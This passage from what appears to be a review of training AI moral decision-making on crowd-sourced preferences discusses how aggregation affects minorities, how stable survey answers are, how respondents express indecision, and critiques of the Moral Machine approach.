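Noothigattu and colleagues object that such weights don't measure social value, which matters here because the algorithm adds them up. Suppose 99% of respondents would choose a patient who rarely drinks over an otherwise identical patient who drinks often. The weights are then 99 to 1, even if every respondent thought the difference was slight and used it only because nothing else separated the two. The exact sizes of the weights can also determine which group has the higher total. Three patients with weights 9, 1 and 1 beat three patients with weights 3, 3 and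 3, although the first group includes the two least favoured patients.

The damage is limited because the weights are only used to choose between sets that help the same number of patients. The method also combines all the answers into one set of weights instead of taking a vote, so a minority's opinion only makes a ratio somewhat smaller.

Lee and colleagues (2019) applied the voting approach to food donations in a project called WeBuildAI. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers take donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Someone must choose each donation's recipient from hundreds of possibilities. The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the choice, including donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. The project combined their preferences with a Borda count, according to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari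 and Lipton, 2023). Averaging the models first is unnecessary because there are so few voters and the decision does not have to be made in the moments before a crash.

Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, report that the models predicted roughly 90% of comparisons. Many of the models were fitted to as many as 100 answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues later reanalysed answers from 19 participants, who each made 45 comparisons involving seven features such as poverty, distance and past donations. Their linear models predicted 79.5% of held-out answers, and having fewer answers per person may explain the gap. Both figures are well above the Life Jacket results.

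### How a minority fares under averaging

Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length stops one voter from outweighing two, but it doesn't guarantee a minority a fair share of the decisions. Feffer and colleagues study a population of two groups, in which everyone in the majority has the same list of weights and everyone in the minority has another. If each list is drawn as an arrow of length one, the average is an arrow between the two, closer to the majority's.

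If dilemmas point in every direction equally often, the two groups disagree about a share of them equal to the angle φ between their arrows divided by 180°. Let α be the minority's share of the population and ψ the angle between the majority's arrow and the average. Then

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and the minority wins a share ψ/φ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

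| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than a proportional 30% of the disputes, and its share of wins falls as the groups move apart, which is when it has the most to lose. On these assumptions, averaging still gives the minority more influence than a majority vote on each dilemma would, because a solid bloc of 70% would win every such vote at any angle.

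The minority does even worse if the groups report their weights strategically. Suppose the majority's true weights are (1, 0) and the minority, again 30% of the population, reports (0, 1). If the majority reports about (0.90, −0.43), its second weight cancels the minority's, and the average points along (1, 0). The majority then wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues show that a majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. The two groups don't always settle on a stable pair of reports, but when they do, the majority wins every disputed case.

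This seems unlikely on the Moral Machine, where visitors chose between pictures without knowing that anyone would average their weights, and a million of them would have had to coordinate. It is a more realistic worry for a panel of a few dozen stakeholders who know each other and care who gets the food. To keep the analysis simple, Feffer and colleagues also assume that everyone in a group has the same opinions, but they argue that the problems don't disappear when opinions vary within groups.

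### What one answer per person hides

Protecting a minority requires data that shows it exists. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out how many answers per person this takes. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, that the researcher can ask about any combination of features, and that the population is large.

One comparison per person is enough to find the average voter. Let *q* be the difference in features between the two alternatives in a question, scaled to length one, and let *Q*(*q*) be the share of people who choose the first. If the questions point in all directions equally often, then

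average voter = (1/*c*) × the average of *Q*(*q*) *q* over all questions

where *c* depends only on the number of features. Questions that more people answer with "the first" pull the total further in their direction. Since the average voter is all that is needed to maximise total utility, a single answer from each person can identify the alternative that does so.

The average voter doesn't show how far people differ. In an example based on one in the paper, half the people in one town always favour the younger person and half always favour the older one. In a second town, half always favour women and half always favour men. Each town splits 50–50 on every question, and the average voter in both has weights of zero. Yet a rule that favours the young would upset half of the first town and leave the second indifferent.

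Asking each person two questions distinguishes the towns. Everyone chooses between a young woman and an old man, then between a young man and an old woman. In the first town, each person picks the younger one both times or the older one both times, while in the second, each person picks the younger one exactly once. Ge and colleagues prove that, with enough people, two comparisons per person are always enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. One graded answer, which records whether the person *strongly* prefers the first alternative, is also almost always enough.

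The Moral Machine and Life Jacket datasets both have far more than two comparisons per person, so they can in principle show how opinion is divided. Noothigattu and colleagues lose this information later, when they average. The problem is more serious for data used to train language models because, as Ge and colleagues point out, researchers typically don't record who gave which answer.

A rule can take this spread into account. One option Ge and colleagues consider is to score each alternative by its average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation. An alternative that everyone moderately likes can then beat one that most people love and the rest hate.

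### Lotteries, floors and vetoes

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest modifying their method slightly, by summarising the voters with a few models instead of one. A large minority, such as the roughly one quarter of Moral Machine choices that follow a high-status-first pattern, could then have its own model. But the theorem covers only a single model, so the choice of voting rule would matter again.

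Another remedy, called random dictatorship, is to draw one person at random for each dilemma and let that person's model decide. A group that makes up 30% of the population then wins 30% of its disputes on average, and nobody gains by misreporting, because a report counts only when its author is drawn. Feffer and colleagues discuss this method as an alternative but note that it has serious shortcomings. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who analysed it in the 1970s, called such solutions unattractive.

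The main drawback of a lottery is that it ignores how much people care. In the example with three voters, it picks X two times out of three, for an expected total of 3. Choosing Y would give 5, and even a coin toss would give 3.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a lottery can lose nearly all of the possible welfare. They then measured the loss on real preferences. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so 0.41 is roughly a 70–30 split.

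| Data | Welfare lost by the lottery | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The lottery's loss is smallest where people mostly agree. In the kidney and food data, people tend to want the same things but differ over how much each one matters, while Moral Machine visitors often want opposite things. However, the individual models correctly predicted only 60.1% of held-out Moral Machine answers, so part of that disagreement, and of the 41.8%, is probably noise. All four figures also depend on treating fitted weights as comparable amounts of welfare, the assumption that made the three-voter example hard to judge.

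Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose a welfare floor. The designer maximises total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen level, such as what they would get if a coin toss decided everything. This amounts to averaging the weights again with extra influence for the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In a test on 2,387 people's judgments of chatbot answers, plain averaging left some people worse off than a coin toss would, and the floor prevented this. The resulting loss to everyone else came mostly from a small number of people with unusual preferences. With only one dilemma to decide, a floor set at the coin-toss level can rule out everything except a coin toss. For example, if voters 1 and 2 want X and voter 3 wants Y, favouring either option leaves someone worse off than a coin toss would. Over many kinds of dilemma there is more room for compromise, because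 each group can win the cases that matter most to it.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* instead gives minorities a veto. Its rules sort options into those that society consents to and those it doesn't, and leave the final choice to a later step. In the basic version, a group that makes up 20% of the voters can block an option if every member disapproves of it and ranks it in the bottom fifth of the options. A second version compares the size of the group with the number of people who approve of the option. If the other 80% all approve, the group can block an option that its members all rank in the bottom quarter. If more than half of the voters disapprove of an option, they can block it wherever they rank it.

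The researchers tested these rules on 60 sets of kidney patients, with 301 voters, and 60 sets of policies for driverless cars, with 137 voters whose weights came from Moral Machine data. Accepting whatever a majority approved failed to protect minorities in 37 of the kidney sets, where it let through at least one patient whom a minority could have blocked under the basic veto. This never happened in the driverless-car sets. In all 120 sets, the basic veto accepted something that fewer than half of the voters approved. The second version avoided both problems.

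These results depend on approvals that the researchers inferred rather than collected. The kidney respondents never said which patients were unacceptable, so the researchers counted a patient as approved if a respondent's fitted score for that patient was above zero. They also derived the Moral Machine approvals from fitted weights, and every one of the 60 sets contained a policy that all the voters approved, a much easier case than two evenly divided towns. The 137 voters are countries, not people, so a minority of countries can block a policy under these rules, but a minority within a country has no separate vote because its judgments are averaged into the country's.

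## Testing whether the answers can serve as training targets

Individual models are trained on recorded answers, and voting rules then combine those models, but neither step checks whether people would give the same answers again. Someone who picks patient A on Monday may pick patient B on Thursday. If so, a model trained on Monday's answer has learned from a label the person would no longer give, and a survey that asks each question only once can't reveal this.

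### The same question, days apart

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people the same questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another. Each session had 60 questions, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session (twice per session in the larger study). The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' sides to make the repeats harder to recognise.

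They designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In the larger study, more than 99% of the answers to each easy pair favoured the same patient, and people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, people gave their usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. In one of these pairs, patient A would gain ten years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years for a kidney, while patient B would gain twenty years, has no dependents and has waited three years. Answers split 53% to 47%, and the average person went against their usual answer about one time in seven.

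Misclicks don't explain this. People saw a confirmation window after every choice and went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues ran a similar study with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, usually about two days apart, and 132 completed all five. Each session again had 60 pairs, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient.

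Both studies measure response stability as the share of showings on which a person gives their more frequent answer. This overstates stability because researchers identify the more frequent answer only after seeing the responses. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would score 66% on average, not 50%. A departure rate of 20% on the hardest pair is therefore more than half the 34% that guessing would produce.

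Even if a survey repeats each question only once, its designer can estimate how often people depart from a settled answer. If they do so at random with probability *e*, their two answers differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). So if 18% of repeated answers differ, the designer should estimate that people depart from their settled answer 10% of the time, not 18%.

### The cap on accuracy

Suppose a person has a settled answer to every question but departs from it at random 10% of the time. A model that always predicts the settled answer will be right 90% of the time. No model can have a higher expected accuracy, however many answers it learns from, because nothing in the question shows when the person will depart from their settled answer.

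The cap on accuracy depends on the mix of questions. If people are 99% stable on easy pairs and 86% stable on hard ones, a test with four easy pairs for every hard one has a cap of 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 86%, or 96.4%. A test with only hard pairs has a cap of 86%, so the same model could score about ten points lower on it.

Noise in the test answers also hides some of what a model has learned. If a model matches the settled answer with probability *a*, and the departures are unrelated to the model's mistakes, its measured accuracy is

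*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With *e* = 10%, a measured accuracy of 82% means the model matches 90% of the settled answers. The correction is rough because people waver most on close cases, which are also the cases models get wrong.

The Life Jacket survey repeated no scenarios, so the cap on prediction accuracy is unknown. No model predicted more than 65% of the held-out answers. If noise alone were the reason, respondents would have departed from their settled answers 35% of the time, far more often than people did on the hardest kidney pair. Most of the shortfall more likely comes from having too few answers per person.

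### A change of mind or noise?

Suppose two people each see the same pair of patients ten times, and each picks A six times and B four times. Both have a response stability of 60%, but one answers A six times in a row and then B four times, while the other switches back and forth. The first person seems to have changed their mind, because answers in random order would form two unbroken blocks only about 1% of the time. With six showings and three answers of each kind, the same pattern would arise by chance 10% of the time, so three sessions with two showings each are too few to tell from one pair whether a person changed their mind.

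Repeating questions within a session helps distinguish noisy answers from changes of mind. If people answer with constant noise, two answers given ten minutes apart should disagree as often as two given a week apart. If people change their minds between sessions, the answers a week apart should disagree more.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for change by fitting a separate model to each person's answers from each session and comparing the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. They then divided people at the median on this measure and on response stability. This gave 147 people who were stable on both measures, 153 who were unstable on both, and about fifty in each of the two groups that were stable on only one.

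Models of the 153 were clearly worse. When the researchers fitted a neural network with a Bradley-Terry output to each person, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. They also trained a small language model, GPT-2, on everyone's answers together. Its gap was 5 points, though it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Part of the gap comes from the cap, since no model can predict a random departure.

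The session models are weaker evidence that priorities changed. Sixty noisy answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so two models of a person whose priorities never changed would still differ, and they would differ more if the person answered more carelessly. The same problem affects the finding that unstable people seem to use more features, because a model fitted to random answers gives weight to features the person ignored.

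Two other results are harder to explain by constant noise. Models trained on a person's different sessions agreed less as the time between the sessions grew, although the correlation was small (−0.12). For the most unstable group, a model trained on one session usually predicted less accurately the further ahead the predicted session was. Some people's priorities probably drifted over those two weeks, but the drift looks modest compared with the noise.

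Even when someone's answers really change, the later ones may not be the better training target. People with stable answers tended to rely increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case the early answers are the better target. They also suggest that participants may have worked out what they thought by making the choices, in which case the later answers are better. Giving recent answers more weight suits only the second case. A fitting method that tolerates noisy labels suits neither, because it treats the change as an error. The choices look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to ask people why their answers changed.

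### What people say matters to them

Asking people directly what matters to them is another way to check the labels. In the Life Jacket survey, rules built from stated importance matched 65.2% of choices, and people's stated order of importance had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.37 with the order that best fit their choices. Mohsin and colleagues read the low correlation as evidence that people are inconsistent.

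Another explanation is that the choices don't determine the whole fitted order. A lexicographic rule uses its sixth feature only when two passengers tie on the first five, which almost never happens in thirty comparisons, so the bottom of the order is close to arbitrary. Suppose a person's choices settle the top two places and leave the other five to chance. Of the 21 pairs of features, 11 would be in the right order, and the other 10 would be right or wrong equally often. Tau would then average 11/21, or 0.52, even for someone with perfect self-knowledge. If the choices settled only the top place, it would average 0.29. The observed 0.37 lies between these figures, so we can't conclude from it that people misreport their priorities.

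Respondents also state a feature's importance without specifying the range of values it applies to. The respondent in the earlier example of a utility model had weights of −0.03 per year of age and 0.02 per point of survival gain. Ages in the survey span 67 years and can change the score by about 2, while survival gains span 49 points and can change it by about 1. Age therefore looks about twice as important in this person's choices. If the gains had run from 0 to 100, the two features would have looked equally important, even though the person's values were the same.

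Participants who finished all five sessions of the kidney study also rated and ranked the features and described their strategy. Surprisingly, the people whose answers were most stable gave ratings that were furthest from the fitted importance. They relied on a few features but said that several mattered. The difference was borderline (*p* = 0.05), and the rankings showed no such pattern. Still, the result suggests that a person can answer very consistently by a rule that they wouldn't describe as their own.

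When people's stated principles and their choices disagree, the choices aren't necessarily the better training target. Someone who says income shouldn't matter but whose choices favour the rich may be hiding a preference, or may have one they would like to lose. A model meant to predict this person's next choice should be trained on their choices. If the model will allocate something, it would be wise to show the person the discrepancy first.

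### What people say while they decide

The kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues show more closely how people arrive at such answers. The interviewers asked twenty members of the public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and to talk through three pairs of patients. They tailored one pair to each person, so that two features the person had called relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues, who had found that people often changed their answers to them. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

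The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Several participants based a threshold on this figure, ignoring the time a patient had waited until it approached five years and then treating it as urgent. They cared about the difference between four and six years of waiting but little about the difference between one and three. A different briefing might have moved the threshold or removed it.

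People may waver partly because they give patients points and compare the totals. When four features favour each patient, someone who counts features gets a tie and could easily break it differently next time. A model with smooth weights would represent that choice as a slight preference.

The same feature could also stand for different principles. Some people considered a patient's drinking because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. Labels record only the choice and not the reason for it, so the two groups' labels would match until the survey included a patient who had stopped drinking years ago.

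Six of the twenty said they were unsure of their judgments, and some added that more information about the patients might change their decision. An ordinary survey would have recorded only a choice of A or B for them and for the four who changed their minds.

### "I can't decide"

A survey can let people say that they can't decide. In 2021, McElfresh and colleagues proposed several models of such answers, in which each option has one score. Depending on the model, a person is undecided when the two scores are too close, when both options are unattractive, or when both are very attractive. In the accompanying kidney experiments, people often answered that they were undecided. Flanigan and Si (2026) compare the 2021 models with their own in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*.

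Flanigan and Si assume that one person can hold several priorities, each with its own authority. In each question, some priorities may favour A and others B. Their model adds up the weighted evidence for each side separately. The total of the two sums measures how much is at stake, and the difference measures how clear the choice is. If the total is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is large enough but the difference is a small fraction of it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, the person chooses A or B.

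In this invented example, indifference means a total below 0.25, and conflict means a difference of less than a quarter of the total.

| Patients | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | indifference |
| A has three children, B would gain twenty more years | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.02 | conflict |
| A has three children, B would gain one more year | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.39 | A |

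A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats the top two rows as the same question and predicts a nearly even split in both. But a person might happily toss a coin to choose between the nearly identical patients and be appalled at doing so for the other pair. One interviewee, faced with a choice like the second, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interview transcripts.

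When a form forces undecided people to choose, how they choose affects what a model learns. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with known weights on five features. When undecided, these people followed one of three habits, while the learning program assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry answers. The table shows how much of the available value the resulting decision rule lost, measured by the simulated person's own weights.

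| Habit when undecided | Average loss | Loss on the worst possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that settles it | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because most decisions aren't close. But the fitted weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters to anyone reading them as a statement of the person's values.

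Besides preventing these errors, recording indecision made the learned weights more accurate. In a run with wide zones of indecision (both thresholds at 0.4), a learner that used the undecided answers reached a weight error of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. With forced choices the error was 0.16, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the model assumed. When the learner discarded the undecided answers, the error was 0.34.

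An undecided answer is informative because it limits the weights from both sides. If someone prefers a parent of one to a childless passenger ten years younger, we learn only that they value a dependent at more than ten years of age. If they can't decide when the gap is thirteen years, we learn that the value is about thirteen years.

This counts against dropping ties before training, as Mohsin and colleagues did. A single "can't decide" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict, so the designer doesn't need an elaborate form.

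The size of the benefit is less certain with real people. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, while a tired respondent might answer "undecided" to avoid thinking. The learner also selected its questions by active learning, so random questions may produce fewer useful undecided answers. Even in the simulation, forced choices did better when the zones of indecision were widest.

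### Priorities about the whole pattern

Some moral priorities don't determine a clear choice in a single case. Suppose a hospital has two kidneys to give, each of which can go to a patient from the north or one from the south, and a survey respondent wants each area to get one. If the survey asks who should get the first kidney, this preference doesn't favor either patient. Flanigan and Si use a similar example, in which an even division scores 1 and any other division scores 0.

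| If the second kidney goes to | First to the north scores | First to the south scores | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the north | 0 | 1 | south |
| the south | 1 | 0 | north |

The right answer depends entirely on what happens to the other kidney, which the question doesn't specify. If the respondent gives both possibilities equal weight, the arguments for north and south cancel out.

Now suppose that this respondent also slightly prefers the north, where their family lives, and gives equal division 90% of the weight and family 10%. Equal division cancels out of every question, so only the family preference affects the answers, and the respondent favors the north each time. A model trained on these answers could predict them perfectly, but it would send both kidneys north. By the respondent's own weights, that policy is worth 0.10, close to the worst available, while one kidney each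 is worth 0.95.

Flanigan and Si prove two results about this. The first covers every model that gives each option a score and predicts choices from the difference between scores, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller. These models are exactly the special case of Flanigan and Si's framework in which no priority depends on what happens in other cases and both thresholds for indecision are zero. Under those conditions, the priorities' contributions to an option add up to a single score, and the difference between two options' scores equals the evidence for one minus the evidence for the other. Conversely, any such score can serve as a single priority that judges each case separately.

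They also find that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the weight of a priority that cancels out completely, as equal division does here. The same answers are compatible with any weight from zero to just below one, so collecting more of them doesn't help. The priority's only effect is to make the answers noisier. With 90% of the weight on equal division, the evidence from everything else shrinks to a tenth of its size, and a researcher could easily mistake the person's strong concern for fairness as carelessness.

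Partial cancellation can be just as misleading. Suppose the respondent thinks 55% of kidneys should go north and 45% south, and scores a policy by its squared distances from these targets.

- One kidney each scores −0.005.
- Both to the north scores −0.405.
- Both to the south scores −0.605.

If the other kidney goes south, sending this one north improves the score by 0.6. If the other goes north, sending this one south improves it by 0.4. On average, sending this one north scores 0.1 higher, so the respondent leans north on both questions. The model again learns "always north", even though the respondent's ideal was nearly an even split.

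These examples assume that respondents treat every possible background as equally likely, and real people probably don't. Someone who believes the south has been neglected for years will tend to answer "south", and this answer carries information about fairness. But it would be wrong to train a model to favour the south forever, because the same person would want it to stop once the south had caught up.

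The Life Jacket dilemma mostly avoids this problem because there is only one plane and one jacket, but a kidney programme makes thousands of decisions, and so would a fleet of driverless cars. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe in words what they want from the rule as a whole, turning each priority into a formula, and using the comparisons only to estimate the weights. That would help with partial cancellation, though turning the priorities into formulas would be delicate. Where the cancellation is complete, the survey also needs questions about more than one case at a time.

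### Judgments that depend on past allocations

Chen, Williams and colleagues, in *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (2023), did ask about sequences of decisions. In their scenario, a cure for a deadly epidemic is in limited supply. Each of 33 Mechanical Turk workers answered 20 questions, choosing between two plans for the next phases of distribution. The form showed how many people in each of six overlapping groups would be cured, die or remain at risk. The groups included the elderly, caregivers, essential workers and people who had followed public health advice.

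To let priorities change along the way, Chen and colleagues gave each group a weight *w* and a cap *c*. If a share *x* of each group has received the cure, the value of the situation is

*R* = Σ *wᵢ* min(*xᵢ*, *cᵢ*)

Curing more of a group adds value at a constant rate until the share cured reaches the group's cap, and nothing after that. Suppose caregivers have a weight of 3 and a cap of 40%, while the elderly have a weight of 2 and a cap of 80%. When 20% of each group has been cured, curing another 10% of caregivers adds 0.3 and curing another 10% of the elderly adds 0.2, so caregivers come first. When 50% of each group has been cured, curing more caregivers adds nothing, so the elderly come first. Under a model with fixed weights, this person's answers would look inconsistent.

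When few people had been cured, survey respondents most often gave caregivers top priority. As more people were cured, essential workers, the elderly and those who had followed health advice rose in priority. Military personnel started slightly ahead of some other groups but soon fell to last.

Chen and colleagues claim no statistical significance for these patterns, and some of them follow from the model's form. For example, a formula with caps and positive weights always makes the average value of curing a group rise more slowly as more of the group is cured, a pattern they remark fits the intuition of diminishing returns. The reasons people wrote down are better evidence. One person justified a choice by writing "Large number of elderly and medically vulnerable are cured", which refers directly to what had already happened.

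They also point to a real case at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, where staff couldn't evacuate all their patients from the storm-damaged hospital. Over several days, the staff shifted from putting the most vulnerable first towards getting the most benefit overall. A survey on any one of those days would have recorded only part of their view.

### Offering a way out

A person may answer a forced choice consistently and sincerely and still want neither option. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds two options to each of 307 written dilemmas. A "compromise" keeps an important aim from each side. A "reframed" option changes the problem, for instance by involving someone the dilemma left out. In an invented example, a nurse can report a colleague's mistake or keep quiet. A compromise would be to give the colleague until Friday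 to report it, and a reframed option would be to ask the hospital to review all such mistakes without naming anyone.

Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers took the most popular answer. That answer was the compromise in about 35% to 38% of dilemmas, the reframed option in about 25%, and one of the two original options in only about 40%.

Two of the four options were new, so random answers would have given the new options half the choices and the reframed option 25%. The clear result is the popularity of compromise, though it varied with the subject. People rarely compromised in the dilemmas about safety and security that involved human conflicts. Choi and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment on war dilemmas by Guzmán and colleagues, in which 71% of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once.

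The 15 language models tested chose the new options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. Human judges chose them 60% and 62% of the time, respectively. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a researcher who tests a survey on language models could badly misjudge how attractive its options are to people.

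Some forced choices are unavoidable, such as who gets the only life jacket. Policies usually allow compromise. For example, a hospital can set aside some kidneys for the patients who have waited longest and give the rest to those who would gain the most years of life. If a model is trained only on choices between two patients, its data has no label for that policy, even if most respondents would have preferred it.

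### Checks for a survey designer

- Repeat about six scenarios of varying difficulty, both within a session and some days later, with the features and sides shuffled.
- Estimate the cap on accuracy from repeats that are as difficult as the test questions, and report it beside the model's score.
- When a person's answers conflict, show them both answers and ask which one they stand by, and why.
- Include a "can't decide" button, and use those answers in training.
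- When asking how important a feature is, state the range it covers in the survey.
- Ask some questions about a whole series of decisions, and tell respondents what happened in earlier cases.
- In a pilot, let people write in the option they would have preferred.

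## Deciding what the trained model may be used for

Even if a model predicted people's answers perfectly, a hospital or car maker would still need a reason to follow it. The usual argument for doing so is that philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory, that machines will face moral choices anyway, and that pooling many people's judgments may cancel out individual mistakes.

### No agreed theory

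Noothigattu and colleagues based their case for voting on the lack of agreement among ethicists. Ethicists disagree about complete moral theories, but people agree on many narrower questions. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) report that the vast majority of their survey respondents thought race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. A designer can make a system ignore these factors without settling which moral theory is correct.

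A vote still requires moral principles. Someone has to decide who votes, what the voters know about the patients, and which voting rule to use, and these choices can change the winner.

### Choices that designers make by default

A driverless car that loses its brakes will hit something whether or not anyone has programmed a preference. Value judgments also enter much more ordinary software, such as the camera system that labels the objects in front of a car. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the system rates a shape as 60% likely to be street and 40% likely to be a dog. The standard rule picks the likelier label, "street". But if mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, the expected harm is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the label "street" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "dog", so the car should treat the shape as a dog. The standard rule treats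 all mistakes as equally bad, which few people would accept if asked.

Chan and colleagues collected 5,045 proposals from the public about how bad different mistakes would be. People who took the passenger's perspective gave significantly different answers from people who imagined being outside the car. The differences were large enough to affect how reliably the system detected pedestrians at a dangerous distance. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor advise against using these answers in cars.

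Designers therefore can't avoid such choices, but that doesn't mean a crowd should make them. Sometimes it's better to change the circumstances. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, suggests guardrails, well-placed crosswalks and clear sightlines, so that fewer cars meet a pedestrian they can't avoid. For the remaining cases, Jaques thinks the fairest rule might involve chance.

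### Which mistakes cancel out

Conitzer and colleagues claimed only that pooling judgments cancels out *idiosyncratic* mistakes. In an invented example, respondents choose between two patients, one of whom is the right choice. When the patients have equal incomes, each respondent independently has a 60% chance of choosing correctly. When the right choice is the poorer patient, a prejudice shared by all respondents lowers that chance to 40%.

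| Number of voters | Majority is right, equal incomes | Majority is right, poorer patient should win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If one case in five is of the second kind, a vote among 101 people is right 79% of the time overall, compared with 56% for a single respondent. But the overall figure doesn't show that, under the vote, poor patients lose nearly every case they should win.

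The Moral Machine voting system appears to contain a prejudice of this kind. A reporter for The Outline's *What would the average human do?* asked Ariel Procaccia, one of its designers, whom the system would kill in various crashes. If it must kill either a homeless person or someone who isn't homeless, it kills the homeless person.

Researchers can also pool people's reasons instead of their votes. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) used disputes from the Reddit forum that also supplied the Scruples stories. A language model turned written explanations into logical statements with confidence weights, and a program then searched for the verdict most consistent with them. Its verdicts differed from the most popular ones 62% of the time, and independent evaluators agreed with it 86% of the time. The pooling method evidently matters a great deal. But a prejudice that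 most people express in their explanations could survive this method too, and the language model may misread some of the reasons.

### From what people prefer to what is right

Many critics object that a survey records what people prefer, which doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. *The Immoral Machine* (2019), by the philosopher John Harris, reconstructs the argument for programming cars from survey answers in four steps:

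1. Find out which outcomes the public prefers.
2. Claim that these outcomes have popular acceptance and are the best solutions.
3. Presume that this agreement makes them morally permissible.
4. Conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare some people and condemn others.

Harris rejects all four steps. The third needs its own argument because it moves from a fact about people's opinions to a claim about what is morally permitted.

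*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) considers the argument that following people's combined preferences produces the most good overall. It points out that people may answer from personal desires or prejudices instead of estimating the overall good. Adding up such answers would not show which action does the most good.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers also misuse the dilemmas themselves. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion. Most people would divert a trolley to save five at the cost of one, but would not kill one person directly to save five. Foot wanted to explain the difference, and suggested that duties not to harm usually outweigh duties to help. She used the dilemma to test explanations, and it had no official answer. Scoring a machine by how often it gives the popular answer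 therefore measures its agreement with people, not how ethical it is.

Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts might reply that public acceptance is the best available standard. LaCroix accepts that survey data would then be the right tool, but objects that researchers often present their results as if they measured more than public acceptance.

This is a strong objection to calling a model ethical, but a weaker one to using it. If a dilemma has no right answer, the crowd's answer isn't wrong, and a defender of using the model could appeal to legitimacy instead of accuracy. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that because the public pays for public hospitals, it has some right to have its values represented there. Procaccia told The Outline that the promise of his research depends on whether one believes democracy is the right approach.

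However, democracies do more than count preferences. Jaques notes that the United States Constitution protects minorities from majorities, whereas Feffer and colleagues showed that averaging people's weights gives a minority less than its proportional share of decisions. Citizens can also argue with each other before they vote and remove officials afterwards, but a website that records thirteen clicks from each visitor gives visitors no way to do either.

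### Single crashes and general policies

Engineers complain that trolley-style crashes are extremely rare and that talking about them may frighten the public. Furey and Hill (2020) make a similar complaint in the title of their paper, *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues say it is important to anticipate how people will feel about a car's ethical decisions, because deaths that offend the public could derail the industry.

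Jaques has a deeper objection, which would apply even if such crashes were common. An algorithm is a policy, and a choice that seems acceptable once can be terrible as a general rule. If every car swerved away from children and towards elderly people, children could run around safely in a supermarket car park, while elderly people could hardly go shopping. A rule that spares pedestrians only if they are crossing legally would in effect punish jaywalking with death. Visitors to the Moral Machine see one crash at a time, so they have no reason to think about these effects.

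Bigman and Gray found evidence that people answer differently when asked about policies. They asked 993 Americans which of two driverless cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on structural features, such as how many people it could save. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. About 90% chose the first car, although people strongly favour saving the young when they have to choose between a younger and an older victim.

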